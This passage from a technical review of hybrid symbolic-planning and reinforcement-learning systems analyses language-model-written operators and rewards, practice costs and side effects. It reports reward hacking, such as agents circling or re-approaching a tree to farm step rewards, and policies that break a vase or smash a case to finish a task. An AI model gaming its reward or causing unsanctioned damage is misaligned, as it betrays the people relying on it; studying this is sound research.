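The check eliminates operators that don't help, such as one for wiping the drawer, but it can't eliminate impossible ones. Suppose the language model had suggested taking the pod out of the closed drawer. The system would have copied "not open" into the preconditions, and the language model would have listed "holding the pod" as an effect. The planner would then have found a plan, because its model doesn't include the fact that a gripper can't pass through the front of a drawer.

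Bi-Model observes its effects, but here the language model specifies them before any behaviour exists, so they describe only what the operator is meant to do. The preconditions are also untested, because they are copied from a state that the planner may have predicted but never observed. The operator is written in PDDL, a standard language for planning models, and is therefore closed-world by default. This means the planner assumes that opening the drawer will leave everything else unchanged, before anyone has seen how the robot opens it.

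Lu and colleagues compared this method with an agent that explores by reinforcement learning until it happens to reach a plannable state. Each method had ten runs per task, and each exploration run stopped after a million steps at most:

| Task | Language model and planner | Time | Exploration | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lid covers the pot | 10 of 10 | 75 seconds | 10 of 10 | 86 seconds |
| A nut is on an unfamiliar peg | 10 of 10 | 121 seconds | 0 of 10 | over 7 hours |
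| The pod is in an open box | 10 of 10 | 45 seconds | 0 of 10 | over 7 hours |
| The pod is in a closed drawer | 7 of 10 | 682 seconds | 0 of 10 | over 7 hours |

The times measure different things, because a successful exploration run ends with the lid off the pot, while the language model's run ends with a plan that the robot still has to learn to execute. So in the kitchen task, exploration achieved more in about the same time. In the other three tasks, exploration achieved nothing, and the language model is clearly better because it names the right operator most of the time.

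The tasks also suit a language model. Lu and colleagues chose common objects because these are likely to appear in its training data. They don't explain the three failures with the drawer, and they didn't test objects that behave in unusual ways.

### Turning the effects into rewards

When the robot reaches a plan step that has no executor, it starts training. A second language model writes a reward function for each of the operator's effects, using its definition and a description of the robot's measurements. The function returns a number p between −1 and 1 for the progress made since the last time step. For open(drawer), it measures how much further the handle has moved from the cabinet.

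The effects become subgoals, and the robot trains on them in order. At each step, the reward function goes through the effects the robot has trained on so far. The i-th effect adds 10ⁱ if it holds. The first effect that doesn't hold adds 10ⁱ⁻¹ × p, and the calculation stops there. Once both stages of open-drawer are active, the rewards are:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Not holding the drawer | −1 to 1 |
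| Holding the closed drawer | 10, plus −10 to 10 for progress |
| Holding the open drawer | 10 + 100 = 110 |

As published, the algorithm gives the robot these bonuses at every step, so the best strategy depends on when an episode ends. If the episode ended as soon as the drawer opened, the robot could earn about 1,000 points by holding the closed drawer for 100 steps, compared with 110 for opening it. If the episode continues to its time limit, the robot scores highest by opening the drawer early. The robot did learn to open the drawer, so the bonuses evidently didn't cause this problem in practice.

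A language model can write a bad reward function, so Lu and colleagues ask for three and train a separate agent with each. Every 200,000 steps, they drop the function whose agent reaches the subgoal least often. They compare success rates, not the reward earned, so a function that gives large rewards for pointless movements gains no advantage. For the next subgoal, the language model writes three new functions that reuse the winning function's code.

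The next table compares these agents with two others that had the same operators but no progress rewards. One received a bonus for each subgoal and the other a reward only when all the effects held. The figures are average success rates over ten runs, in percent:

| Operator | Progress rewards from a language model | Subgoal bonuses only | Reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the lid from the pot | 99 | 58 | 0 |
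| Pick up the nut from the peg | 89 | 13 | 0 |
| Pick up the pod from the open box | 100 | 7 | 14 |
| Open the drawer | 99 | 0 | 10 |
| Pick up the pod from the drawer | 99 | 0 | 0 |

Even with the right operator, the robot rarely learned to produce the operator's effects without guidance towards them. The experiment doesn't show whether a language model writes better rewards than an engineer, since no agent used handwritten progress rewards.

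All of these tests took place in simulation. In *Continual Robot Learning via Language-Guided Skill Acquisition*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) also use a language model to create operators and write rewards, and they have deployed their system on a physical robot.

### Building a whole model from a game manual

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with no operators. Its agent plays Craftax, a grid game similar to Minecraft, and a language model proposes a set of operators based on the game's tutorial. Each operator specifies what the agent gains, needs and uses up. The symbolic vocabulary is fixed in advance and includes the contents of the inventory.

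The system discards a proposed operator if no combination of the others can reach its preconditions, or if the others can already achieve its effects. For the task of collecting a diamond, the language model proposed 12 operators, and the system kept 8.

The language model then writes two short programs for each remaining operator, one to test whether the agent has finished and one to calculate the reward. For making a stone pickaxe, the agent gets its main reward when the pickaxe appears in its inventory, and 0.01 for each unit of distance it moves closer to a crafting table.

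The planner arranges the operators into a plan for the goal, and the agent trains a policy for the first operator in the plan that doesn't have one. To practise making a stone pickaxe, the agent first collects wood, builds a table and so on, using policies it has already learned. It moves on to the next operator when the current policy succeeds 30 percent of the time. The language model is used only between training runs, which kept its total cost for all the reported experiments to $2.83.

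### Correcting an operator from recorded attempts

The operators from the manual are only hypotheses. When a policy begins to succeed, the system records ten successful attempts and shows them to the language model, which compares them with the operator and corrects any errors. If the operator changes, the agent discards the partly trained policy and starts training again with the new version.

The recordings include everything that changed during an attempt, because the start and end alone can be misleading. Suppose making an iron pickaxe takes three pieces of iron, but the operator requires only two. The agent will usually fail, but sometimes it finds a third piece nearby and succeeds. Someone who saw only the start and end would conclude that two pieces were enough, whereas the full recording shows the agent picking up the third.

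In practice, the language model's operators mostly required more materials than necessary. The first ones had the agent collect 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron before looking for a diamond, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. These plans were valid but wasted a lot of training time on gathering materials.

If the policy never succeeds, the language model looks at failed attempts and suggests missing preconditions. The researchers guide these corrections with instructions that contain some of their own knowledge of the game. They tell the model not to drop a tool from the preconditions unless a recording proves that the agent didn't need it. They also tell it that if the agent starves, it should add useful items such as a sword rather than "has eaten", since eating once won't keep the agent alive.

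Zabounidis and colleagues compared SCALAR with six standard reinforcement learning agents. They also removed two parts of SCALAR, one after the other. The first was checkpointing, which saves the game at the point where an operator's preconditions hold and usually restarts practice from there. The second was the correction of operators. The table shows success rates in percent:

| Task | Best standard agent | SCALAR | Without checkpointing | Without checkpointing or correction |
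|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a grown plant | 55.3 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 0.0 |
| Collect a diamond | 46.9 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 67.3 |
| Enter the dungeon | 96.5 | 58.4 | 58.9 | 22.9 |
| Unlock the way to the mines | 1.9 | 35.0 | 11.5 | 0.4 |
| Enter the mines | 0.0 | 9.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Correction made a large difference to the first three tasks, where checkpointing hardly mattered. For entering the mines, correction alone raised the success rate from 0 to 1.3 percent, and adding checkpointing raised it to 9 percent, though the paper attributes the whole gain to correction. The comparison with the standard agents is uneven because they received equal rewards for all 22 achievements in the game, whereas SCALAR trained only for the goal in question.

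This focus explains the poor result in the dungeon. The standard agents earned a reward for killing zombies, so they learned to fight, which helped them survive underground. SCALAR's operators for reaching the dungeon didn't include fighting, so its agent avoided it and arrived unprepared. Training a policy on an operator's stated effects doesn't reward it for learning anything the operator leaves out, even if it would be useful later.

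The researchers tested correction most clearly by changing the game's recipes. After they doubled the iron needed for an iron pickaxe, the agent collected a diamond in 5.4 percent of attempts with the old operators and 86.1 percent with corrected ones. After they increased the wood needed for a crafting table from two pieces to three, correction raised success from 0.7 to 86.7 percent. Changing the recipe for an iron sword, which isn't needed for diamonds, made almost no difference.

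These are all errors of quantity. The language model had already learned from similar games that wood leads to tools and tools lead to mining. Zabounidis and colleagues say it is an open question whether their method would work in a world where such assumptions are wrong.

### How a written reward can mislead

A correct operator doesn't help if the reward function trains the agent to do the wrong thing. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, using MiniGrid, the same simulator as SPOTTER. In one task, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 2.3 percent of the time with no added rewards and 58.3 percent with rewards that a language model had written in a single attempt. That average combines very good and very bad reward functions. Success rates had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points when the agent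 was trained repeatedly with the same function, compared with 47.5 points when the function changed each time. Training again with a bad reward function is therefore unlikely to help.

One of the bad functions gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting it and solved the task about 5 percent of the time. Other functions confused the numbers that stand for the agent's actions, or relied on information that the simulator doesn't provide. These mistakes disappeared when the researchers gave the language model a full description of the simulator's interface.

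Some rewards can't cause this kind of circling. Wang and colleagues cite a result that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Adding a reward never changes which policy is best if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function that scores states and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is minus the distance to the door, the agent gains by stepping closer and pays most of it back by stepping away, so it can't profit from going round and round. The progress rewards of Lu and colleagues and of SCALAR also depend on changes in distance, which brings them close to this form, though neither system enforces it.

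Wang and colleagues also tried to repair bad functions. After a short training run, their system warns the language model if the agent's average reward is above 0.5 but its success rate is below 20 percent, and asks for a new version. With up to three rounds of revision, success on the key-and-door task rose to 97.6 percent. But the revision prompt also listed common mistakes. When the first prompt included the same list and a full description of the interface, revision brought no statistically reliable improvement for any of three language models on either of two tasks. Simply writing three functions and choosing the best after a short trial gave 92.3 percent success, which somewhat supports Lu and colleagues' elimination method.

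One of the tasks closely resembles the blocked-door puzzle but also requires the agent to pick up a box at the end. The success rate stayed below 1 percent with every kind of reward, including handwritten ones. But the reward had to guide the agent through the whole task. In a hybrid system, the planner would handle the key and the door, and the agent would only have to learn to move the ball. Wang and colleagues didn't test this combination.

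### Is the operator wrong, or the reward?

If training fails, the operator may be impossible or the reward may be misleading. Lu and colleagues' method gives some evidence for distinguishing the two, because its three agents pursue the same effects with different rewards. If one agent succeeds, the effects are achievable and the other rewards were at fault. If all three fail, either explanation is possible. The published algorithm then resets the environment and asks the language model for operators again, without telling it what went wrong. SCALAR does show the language model the failed attempts, but it asks which preconditions are missing. If the reward was misleading, the language model could respond by adding an unnecessary precondition, such as having a sword.

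An operator can also be wrong even when training succeeds, because success only means that the stated effects occurred. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a rule-based check of the simulator's true state decides whether they occurred, so a faulty reward can't make a failed attempt count as a success. The check also looks for unintended changes to other objects. In SCALAR, the language model writes both the reward and the completion test from the same description, so a mistake in that description could affect both and train the agent to do the wrong thing. The error would probably be noticed only when a later operator needed something the agent didn't have.

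SCALAR's completion test also checks only what the agent gains. Zabounidis and colleagues note that what an operator uses up is "only assumed correct" when a policy finishes. A policy for making a pickaxe could waste iron and still pass. To discourage this, they train each policy together with those that follow it in the plan, so an early policy receives less reward if it leaves too little iron for a later one. This training doesn't discourage wasting resources that the rest of the plan doesn't need.

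Lu and colleagues' operators may also apply too broadly. The variable in open-drawer(?d) covers every drawer, but the robot has practised on only one. If another drawer has a different handle, the planner will still treat it as one the robot can open.

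## How much experience do these systems need?

In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the language model took between 45 seconds and 11 minutes to name the missing operators. The simulated robot arm then needed hundreds of thousands of steps to learn to carry them out. Practice is the slow part of these hybrid systems, so the case for including a planner depends largely on how much practice it saves.

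### Why a planner shortens the search

An agent that explores at random has nothing to learn from until its first reward, so a lot depends on how many actions have to go right before that reward arrives. Suppose the agent has six actions, chooses each with equal probability, and needs k particular actions in a row. It will succeed on about one try in 6ᵏ:

| Required actions (k) | Average number of tries (6ᵏ) |
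|---|---|
| 3 | 216 |
| 5 | 7,776 |
| 10 | 60 million |
| 15 | 470 billion |

In the blocked-door puzzle, an agent facing the ball can pick it up, turn and drop it in three actions. SPOTTER gives a reward at that point because the planner can do the rest, so the agent needs about 216 tries. Without a planner, the agent gets a reward only when the door opens. If fetching and using the key takes another twelve actions, the agent would need about 470 billion tries.

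The real difference is much smaller than this, because many routes lead to the key, the agent can correct a wrong turn, and a Q-learner stops acting at random once it has found a reward. SPOTTER's baselines did eventually learn the puzzle. But every additional action that has to go right multiplies the experience needed for the first success, so having a planner handle most of these actions helps a great deal.

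The saving also depends on when the planner can take over. Suppose two separate obstacles each require three actions. If each one breaks a different step of the plan, RAPid-Learn repairs the first step and then the second, which takes about 216 + 216 = 432 tries. If both obstacles must be cleared before any plan exists, SPOTTER gets no reward for clearing only one, so it has to clear both by chance, which takes about 216 × 216 = 46,656 tries.

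A robot arm can fail at even a short search, because pulling a drawer open takes many small movements in roughly the right direction. In three of the four tasks that Lu and colleagues set, exploration never reached a state from which the planner could have finished the task.

### The published figures

The table shows how much practice the main systems had. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position until the agent succeeds or runs out of time, and a step is a single action.

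| System | Practice | When training ended | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOTTER, blocked door | 20,000 episodes | Length of run set in advance | Q-learning: 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes |
| *RAPid-Learn*, five changes to a crafting game | 1,300 to 28,500 steps, using the fastest version for each change | 96 successes in 100 episodes and an average reward of at least 900 | Pretrained agents: 68,600 to 808,000 steps on four changes, and no success on the hardest |
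| Bi-Model, five changes to a pick-and-place task | "Tens of thousands" of steps | 80 percent success, or 500,000 steps | Reinforcement learning alone: no success in 500,000 steps |
| Lu and colleagues, operators for a robot arm | Roughly 400,000 to 1 million steps per subgoal for the best agent | Worst of three agents dropped every 200,000 steps | Exploration without a language model: a plannable state in one task out of four |
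| ReSYNC, 2D tasks | Up to 500,000 steps per skill | Fixed budget | Learning each recovery afresh: about 22 times as many episodes |
| ReSYNC, 3D tasks | Up to 5 million steps per skill | Fixed budget | As above |
| ReSYNC, simulated training for a real arm | Up to 5 billion steps | Fixed budget | None for training time |

Every competitor that learned the same task and has a figure in the last column needed at least 20 times as much practice as the hybrid system. But the rows can't be compared with one another. The figures for SPOTTER and ReSYNC are limits the researchers chose, so the agents may have learned what they needed much earlier. Sarathy and colleagues found that SPOTTER collected reward faster than its baselines throughout its run, but we can't tell from the 20,000 episodes when it first had a working operator.

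### An episode can be 8 steps or 1,000

A recovery attempt in ReSYNC lasts 8 steps in the household task, 10 in block stacking and 200 in the Lego task. An episode can last 300 steps in RAPid-Learn and 1,000 in Bi-Model. SPOTTER's 20,000 episodes would total 200,000 steps if they averaged 10 steps each, and a million if they averaged 50. A million steps is far more than RAPid-Learn needed for any of its changes.

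The size of a step also varies between systems. The 1,300 steps in the second row are the average for learning to fetch an axe and cut down a tree. The agent had to succeed in 96 of its last 100 episodes, so it must have had about 100 episodes, averaging no more than 13 steps each. So few steps are enough to cross a 12-by-12 grid twice because the agent can use the planner's operator for approaching an object as a single action, which makes a walk across the whole grid count as one step. For a robot arm, by contrast, a step is a movement lasting a fraction of a second.

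The total may also leave out the steps the agent takes to reach the point of failure at the start of each training episode, because the step counter in the published algorithm starts only after the agent gets there.

The stopping rule also affects how fast a system seems to learn. A system that stops at 30 percent success, as SCALAR does for each skill, will seem faster than one that has to reach 96 percent. Faster learning can also mean a lower success rate. The version of *RAPid-Learn* that needed 1,300 steps for the axe succeeded in only 85 percent of test episodes, while another version took 2,350 steps and succeeded in 95 percent.

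For Bi-Model, Lorang and colleagues measured the success rate every 20,000 steps by running 20 test episodes, so differences of a few thousand steps between systems are too small to detect. If these tests also determined when training stopped, a system could pass by luck. A policy with a true success rate of 70 percent will succeed in at least 16 of 20 episodes in about one test in four, and a full run has 25 tests.

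### Did the baselines have a fair chance?

SPOTTER's comparison is fairly strong. Sarathy and colleagues tested it against three Q-learning agents. One could use only the simulator's small actions, while the other two could also use the handwritten programs that SPOTTER's planner uses, such as the one for walking to an object. One of these two also used what it learned about a program to update its estimates for the small actions within that program. All three agents were still much slower, so SPOTTER's advantage can't come only from having ready-made programs. The planning model, which specifies what those programs achieve and when they work, must also contribute.

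With enough training, though, ordinary reinforcement learning overtakes SPOTTER on any particular puzzle. It can find the shortest sequence of movements for the whole task, while SPOTTER divides the task into operators and uses handwritten programs that may not take the fastest route. An agent that will repeat the same task many times may therefore be better off without a planner. SPOTTER's advantage is greater when the agent has little time to learn or when the goal is likely to change.

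The baselines for *RAPid-Learn* had more working against them. They were neural networks that had learned the whole crafting task before the world changed, and then had to adapt. One transferred only its policy, and the other also transferred its estimates of future reward. The table shows the average number of steps each method needed:

| Change | Guided, favouring rarely tried actions | Guided, equal boost | Unguided | Faster baseline |
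|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber requires a special tree and a tap placed beside it | 28,500 | 32,800 | 37,300 | Never learned |
| Trees require an axe and the table is on fire, with axe and water already in the inventory | 4,020 | 4,560 | 6,930 | 176,000 |
| Trees require an axe, which the agent must fetch | 2,350 | 1,300 | 1,490 | 98,000 |
| The table is on fire and the agent must fetch water | 8,610 | 4,400 | 5,120 | 167,000 |
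| Trees can't be broken, only scraped for planks | 6,820 | 2,010 | 1,720 | 68,600 |

The faster baseline needed between 38 and 75 times as many steps as the best hybrid version. *RAPid-Learn* describes the gap as two orders of magnitude, which is true only of the slower baseline.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. The hybrid agent only had to learn the step that failed, whereas the baselines had to adapt a policy for the entire task. The researchers had also reserved spare actions in the baseline networks for whatever the new world might require. During pretraining, every spare action made the agent walk to a tree, so when one of them later became "select the axe", the network had already been trained with that action doing something else.

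However, the table leaves out the baselines' pretraining, which took 247,000 steps for one and 1.48 million for the other. The baselines also couldn't learn the original task until the researchers added rewards for intermediate steps. In an early version, an agent collected these rewards by repeatedly turning away from a tree and approaching it again. The hybrid agent needed no pretraining because people had written its planning model. The researchers acknowledge that this model heavily biases any comparison in the hybrid agent's favour.

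Guided exploration also contributed little to the results in the table. The unguided version beat the version that favours rarely tried actions on three of the five changes. Guidance looks most useful for the rubber tree, but the average saving there was 8,800 steps, while individual runs typically varied by more than 20,000. With only ten runs per method, this could easily be chance. Almost all of the saving over the baselines must therefore come from the planner handling the rest of the task. Guidance did matter for the burning table once the researchers removed the action for approaching objects.

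### What the counts leave out

All of these systems practise in a simulator, which puts the tree, the can or the drawer back after each failed attempt. A robot in a real kitchen would need a person to do this, or a second skill for undoing the first. ReSYNC also relies on its simulator to place the drawer in positions where it has never been, and then to run the physics for 20 steps to check that nothing falls over.

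Someone also has to supply the detector. Lu and colleagues checked each operator's effects against the simulator's true state, which a real robot would have to estimate from camera images. ReSYNC must identify which object caused a failure. Before the main training of the recovery skill, it trains a preliminary version on the ten failures it was given, runs it, and records which objects experience strong forces. The researchers also tried a language model that accepts images, which identified the right object in 89 out of 100 cases, but they haven't yet tested how the remaining errors would affect recovery.

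Checking whether an attempt has succeeded can take more simulation than the attempt itself. Early in ReSYNC's training for block stacking, the simulator has to run a whole plan after every ten small movements to decide whether to reward them. A classifier later replaces most of these runs, but it first needs enough completed runs to learn from. The published budgets of 500,000 or 5 million steps may cover only the recovery policy's movements.

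Running several agents at once also increases the number of steps. If Lu and colleagues drop agents until one of the three is left, the agents together use 600,000 steps in the first round and 400,000 in the second, or a million for one subgoal. The drawer task needs two operators with two subgoals each, so it would take about 4 million steps, although agents that learn quickly may finish earlier.

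Step counts also don't include computing time between steps. Lorang and colleagues report that Bi-Model converged 20 percent faster than HyGOAL. They attribute this partly to Bi-Model needing fewer steps and partly to the computing time HyGOAL spends replaying old attempts and planning.

The largest omission from these counts is probably human work. People wrote the operators and predicates that the planner starts with, and in SPOTTER they also wrote the programs that carry out the operators. For ReSYNC, they chose ten tasks per stage that would cause useful failures. None of the papers includes a count of the hours this work took. The work may be worthwhile for a robot that will use the model for years, but a comparison that counts only practice understates the total effort. The counts also apply to policies that were allowed to cause side effects, and training a policy to avoid them would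 probably take more practice.

### How long would this take on a real robot?

Steps can be converted into hours if we know how many actions the robot takes per second. Lorang and colleagues don't give this rate, so the following estimates assume 20 actions per second, the default in RoboSuite, the simulator they used.

| Practice | Time at 20 actions per second |
|---|---|
| 50,000 steps | 42 minutes |
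| 500,000 steps (Bi-Model's limit) | 7 hours |
| 5 million steps (ReSYNC, 3D tasks) | 69 hours |
| 5 billion steps (ReSYNC, training for the real arm) | 8 years |

At 10 actions per second, all of these times would double. The last two rows are only a rough guide, since ReSYNC uses other simulators that may run at different rates.

The first row amounts to surprisingly little time. A robot that needed "tens of thousands" of steps could adapt within an hour or two, not counting resets between episodes. An episode of 1,000 steps lasts 50 seconds, so 50,000 steps would take at least 50 episodes. If a person needed half a minute to put everything back after each one, resets would add 25 minutes, and shorter episodes would require more resets. Testing would add even more time. Twenty test episodes of up to 1,000 steps can use as many steps as the 20,000 steps of training between tests, so measuring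 progress this carefully could double the time.

Training entirely in simulation isn't necessarily fast. Lu and colleagues report that their exploration runs, which stopped at a million steps, took more than seven hours. If that is the time for a single run, the simulator ran at most 40 steps per second, only twice the robot's speed. ReSYNC runs billions of steps by simulating many copies of the world at once on a graphics processor.

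Simulated experience can be so easy to generate that people use enormous amounts of it. In *Speeding-up Continual Learning through Information Gains in Novel Experiences*, Lorang, Goel and colleagues give the example of Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube, which practised for the equivalent of 10,000 years in simulation and then solved 20 percent of the most thoroughly scrambled cubes. They point out that a robot facing an unexpected change, by contrast, has to respond with very little data.

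### When does a new operator pay for itself?

An agent that stores what it has learned as an operator pays the cost once and can then use the operator many times. Let C be the cost of learning the operator, including any extra experience needed to work out its preconditions and effects. Let N be the number of times the agent uses it in situations where it would otherwise have had to learn again, and let R be the cost of learning again each time. The operator pays for itself when

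C / N < R

For block stacking, ReSYNC allows up to 500,000 steps in the first stage to learn the recovery skill. It then collects another 1,000 runs to turn the skill into an operator that works with other objects. If each run lasted 200 steps, the time limit for tasks in this stage, the operator would take 700,000 steps in total. Learning the skill twice would take 1,000,000, so the operator would save steps by the second time the robot used it.

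By the third stage, ReSYNC collects 6,400 runs because there are more combinations of obstacles to cover. At up to 500 steps each, these could add 3.2 million steps, for a total of 3.7 million. The operator would then have to be useful eight times. This estimate is pessimistic, because many runs will end early and the same data also improves predicates from earlier stages. Still, describing a skill can take several times as many steps as learning it.

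*Recover, Discover, Plan* provides the best experimental evidence. It compares ReSYNC with an agent that learns a new recovery skill for each new failure. That agent needed about 22 times as many episodes as ReSYNC, but the ratio depends on how many different failures the tests contain. If there were only one, the extra data ReSYNC collects would give it no advantage.

However, a sensible agent could store the recovery policy without turning it into an operator, and run it whenever the original step fails instead of learning it again each time. If that policy also works in the new situation, the agent has nothing to relearn, and the operator's only benefit is that the agent avoids failing first. Let D be the extra steps needed to describe the skill and F the average loss, measured in steps, from a failure that the planner could have avoided. The operator is then worthwhile when D / N < F.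 In the block-stacking example, D is up to 200,000 steps. If the robot needs 50 steps to go back and try again after a failure, the operator has to prevent up to 4,000 failures. If the failure breaks something or makes the task impossible, preventing one may be enough.

Both rules count only the uses in which the operator works. After up to 20,000 episodes of learning SPOTTER's operator for moving the ball, the agent could use it for 10,000 episodes of the next puzzle without learning anything new. If someone had moved the door by one cell, N would have been zero, because the policy doesn't carry over. A more general policy may therefore be worth a much longer training time. Every operator also adds a little work to later searches, because the planner has to consider it whether or not it turns out to be useful.

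### Showing the robot what to do

A system can learn a new operator from a person's demonstrations instead of by trial and error. Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* that as few as five demonstrations can be enough, where earlier methods that find predicates by grouping similar states needed fifty or more. Even if each demonstration took a minute, five would take less time than any entry in the table of robot hours.

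The system starts without operators or predicates. Each demonstration comes with a picture of the scene before and after. A person labels the skill, for example as "move", and indicates which pictures show the same situation. This gives a graph in which each situation is a point and each demonstrated skill is an arrow between points. A logic solver then searches for the simplest planning model that would produce the same graph. That model provides the predicates, preconditions and effects, so no one has to write them.

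The same demonstrations teach the robot how to move. The system divides each one into simpler parts, such as reaching for a block, grasping it, carrying it and letting go, and trains a neural network to imitate each part. The network receives information only about the objects that the operator changes, with their positions measured from the robot's gripper, so what it learns about a block in one place can still apply when the block is somewhere else. Lorang and colleagues use the method for stacking, kitchen and assembly tasks, for the Towers of Hanoi, and for a simulated forklift that loads and stores pallets.

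The person also has to label transitions and match pictures, which the number of demonstrations doesn't include. The solver assumes that the graph is complete and correct, and even the Towers of Hanoi with three discs has 27 possible arrangements, so this labelling and matching can be more work than demonstrating the movements. A mistake in matching two pictures could also give the planner an operator that doesn't exist.

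Someone must also know how to get past the obstacle and be able to guide the robot through it. This is easy for an ordinary drawer, so half a million steps of practice would be a waste if the robot can ask for help. Reinforcement learning makes more sense if nobody is available, or if people wouldn't think to demonstrate the best solution. For example, the robot trained with RecoveryChaining learned to straighten a tilted box by pushing it against the back wall of the shelf.

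## Do learned operators cause side effects that the original model would have excluded?

A robot can straighten a tilted box by pushing it against the back wall of a shelf, but the push will also crush anything behind the box. A planner with only the robot's original skills would never have planned this push. Trial and error finds solutions that nobody thought of, including some that nobody would have allowed. Whether the original model would have excluded them depends on what "exclude" means.

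### Three ways a model can exclude a change

- An operator's effects can rule the change out. The operator for using a key lists only changes to the door, so on the closed-world reading the key is still in the agent's hand afterwards.
- A precondition can forbid the action. Suppose a household robot has an operator for sliding a table that requires the table to be empty. The planner will then never slide a table with a vase on it.
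- The model may have no operator that produces the change. If no operator has a broken vase as an effect, every vase stays intact in every plan.

A learned policy can bypass all of these, because preconditions restrict only the planner. The learner works with small movements, which have no symbolic preconditions, so it can push the table with the vase still on it.

An operator may be missing on purpose or by mistake. The gridworld model has no operator for moving a ball aside because, in the puzzle's story, the designer forgot it. The designer of a museum robot might leave out an operator for breaking glass because the robot should never do that. The agent can't tell the two cases apart, since the list of operators doesn't record why one is missing. In both cases the planner finds no plan and the agent starts to explore. If the robot has to fetch a cloth from a locked display case, smashing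 the case makes the task solvable, and Sarathy and colleagues' definition of a stretch task includes this task too.

SPOTTER relies on the agent doing something the planner couldn't have predicted. When the forward search ends without a plan, the planner can't reach the goal from any of the states it visited, so the learner can earn a reward only by reaching a state outside that set. This is harmless in the case of the ball. The handwritten operator for putting things down leaves blocked(door) unknown, so a clear door was consistent with the model, though not guaranteed by it. But in looking for a state outside the set, the agent can change other things too.

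### The reward checks only the subgoal

SPOTTER rewards a subgoal learner only for satisfying its subgoal. Two end states that satisfy the subgoal earn the same reward, even if the agent has wrecked the room in one of them.

Discounting makes this worse because it favours shorter routes. Suppose the agent can clear the door in five actions by knocking over a vase, or in eight by walking around it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first route has a value of 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, and the second has a value of 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. A fully trained policy will knock over the vase every time. If the careful route took twelve actions, its value would fall below SPOTTER's threshold of 0.9, so it could not become an operator on its own.

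Other systems have different rewards with the same gap. *RAPid-Learn* subtracts one point for each step, so walking around the vase would lose the agent three points out of a possible thousand. ReSYNC, the system in *Recover, Discover, Plan*, rewards its recovery policy only if the planner can finish the task afterwards. This discourages some damage, because an attempt earns nothing if the robot breaks something the rest of the plan needs. *RAPid-Learn*'s penalty for dead ends works in a similar way. But neither discourages damage that matters only to a later task or to the people who live in the house.

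ReSYNC's policies also can't steer around a vase that wasn't involved in the failure, because each policy receives information about only the objects that were. Adding a penalty for broken vases wouldn't fix this, although it might make the policy more cautious in general. The paper lists learning what other information to include as future work.

### A vase next to the door

Suppose a vase stands near the blocked door, and the planner tracks it with the fluent intact(vase). The agent has learned to move the ball out of the way, but it breaks the vase in 30 percent of runs. The effects of its new operator are the seven fluents of SPOTTER's subgoal, which don't include the vase. What the planner expects depends on how it reads the operator:

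| Model | Predicted value of intact(vase) | Goal: open the door | Goal: open the door and keep the vase intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world operator | True | The plan works, and the vase breaks in 30 percent of runs | The planner uses the same plan, which fails in 30 percent of runs |
| Open-world operator with no static fluents | Unknown | The plan works, and the vase breaks in 30 percent of runs | The planner can't use the operator, so the agent has to learn another |
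| No fluent for the vase | None | The plan works, and the vase breaks in 30 percent of runs | Nobody can state this goal |

A closed-world operator gives the planner a false prediction. If the plan later calls for putting flowers in the vase, that step will fail in three runs out of ten. The error grows with repeated use. If the agent moves a ball past the same vase three times, the vase has a 0.7³, or 34 percent, chance of surviving, but the planner still predicts that it will be intact.

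SPOTTER's operators avoid the false prediction because they don't declare anything static. Under this open-world reading, the planner treats the vase's state as unknown after the ball has moved and won't build a plan that relies on it. But the planner doesn't avoid the operator, because its search doesn't penalize unknown values. If the goal is only to open the door, the vase breaks just as often as before.

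This caution can also keep the planner from finding a plan. The operator in Sarathy and colleagues' supplement has 145 preconditions and seven effects, and six of the seven concern fluents that also appear in the preconditions. The planner therefore treats the other 139 facts as unknown after it applies the operator. One of them is that the agent isn't holding the ball. The handwritten operator for picking something up requires this fact, so the planner can't plan to pick up the ball again, even though its predicted state still has the agent facing the ball with empty hands. The detector would show whether the agent was holding the ball as soon as the agent had moved it, but SPOTTER needs a complete plan before it starts to act.

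The same operator has the agent put down the key. The operator lists this apparent side effect, so the planner can include a step to fetch the key again. Problems come from changes that the operator doesn't list.

### What happens if the goal mentions the vase

If the planner tracks the vase, SPOTTER can learn to leave it intact, because regression carries the vase back to the subgoal. Let the goal be {open(door), intact(vase)}. Using the key produces the first fluent and leaves the second alone, so before that step the planner needs

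{nexttofacing(agent, door), holding(agent, key), locked(door), intact(vase)}

None of the earlier steps affects the vase either, so intact(vase) stays on the list back to the start of the plan. The subgoal for moving the ball now has eight fluents instead of seven. A learner with this subgoal earns a reward only if the vase is still intact.

The published subgoal already contains a fluent of this kind, locked(door). An agent that unlocked the door while moving the ball would get no reward from that learner. In this sense, SPOTTER's learners preserve facts, but only those that the goal or the remaining steps depend on.

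The acceptance threshold helps as well. A policy that breaks the vase in 30 percent of runs can't have a value above 0.7 for the new subgoal, so SPOTTER would reject it. Rarer damage could still get through. If the vase breaks in 5 percent of runs and the other runs take five actions, the value is 0.95 × 0.96, or 0.91, and the operator passes. It now lists intact(vase) as an effect, which is wrong one time in twenty. (The published puzzles are deterministic, but the average comes out the same if the vase breaks from 5 percent of the starting states.)

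The agent also has to learn the behaviour again, because its old operator for moving the ball leaves the vase's state unknown and the planner can't use it for the new goal. If the next goal mentions a lamp, the agent needs another operator. SPOTTER's main advantage is that it can reuse an operator for different goals, and this advantage shrinks with each additional thing that someone wants left unchanged.

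None of this helps if no fluent represents whether the vase is broken. The detector then returns the same symbolic state whether the vase is whole or in pieces, so the planner can't predict the damage, the goal can't be written to exclude it, and checking every fluent afterwards wouldn't reveal it.

### A repair that broke the next step

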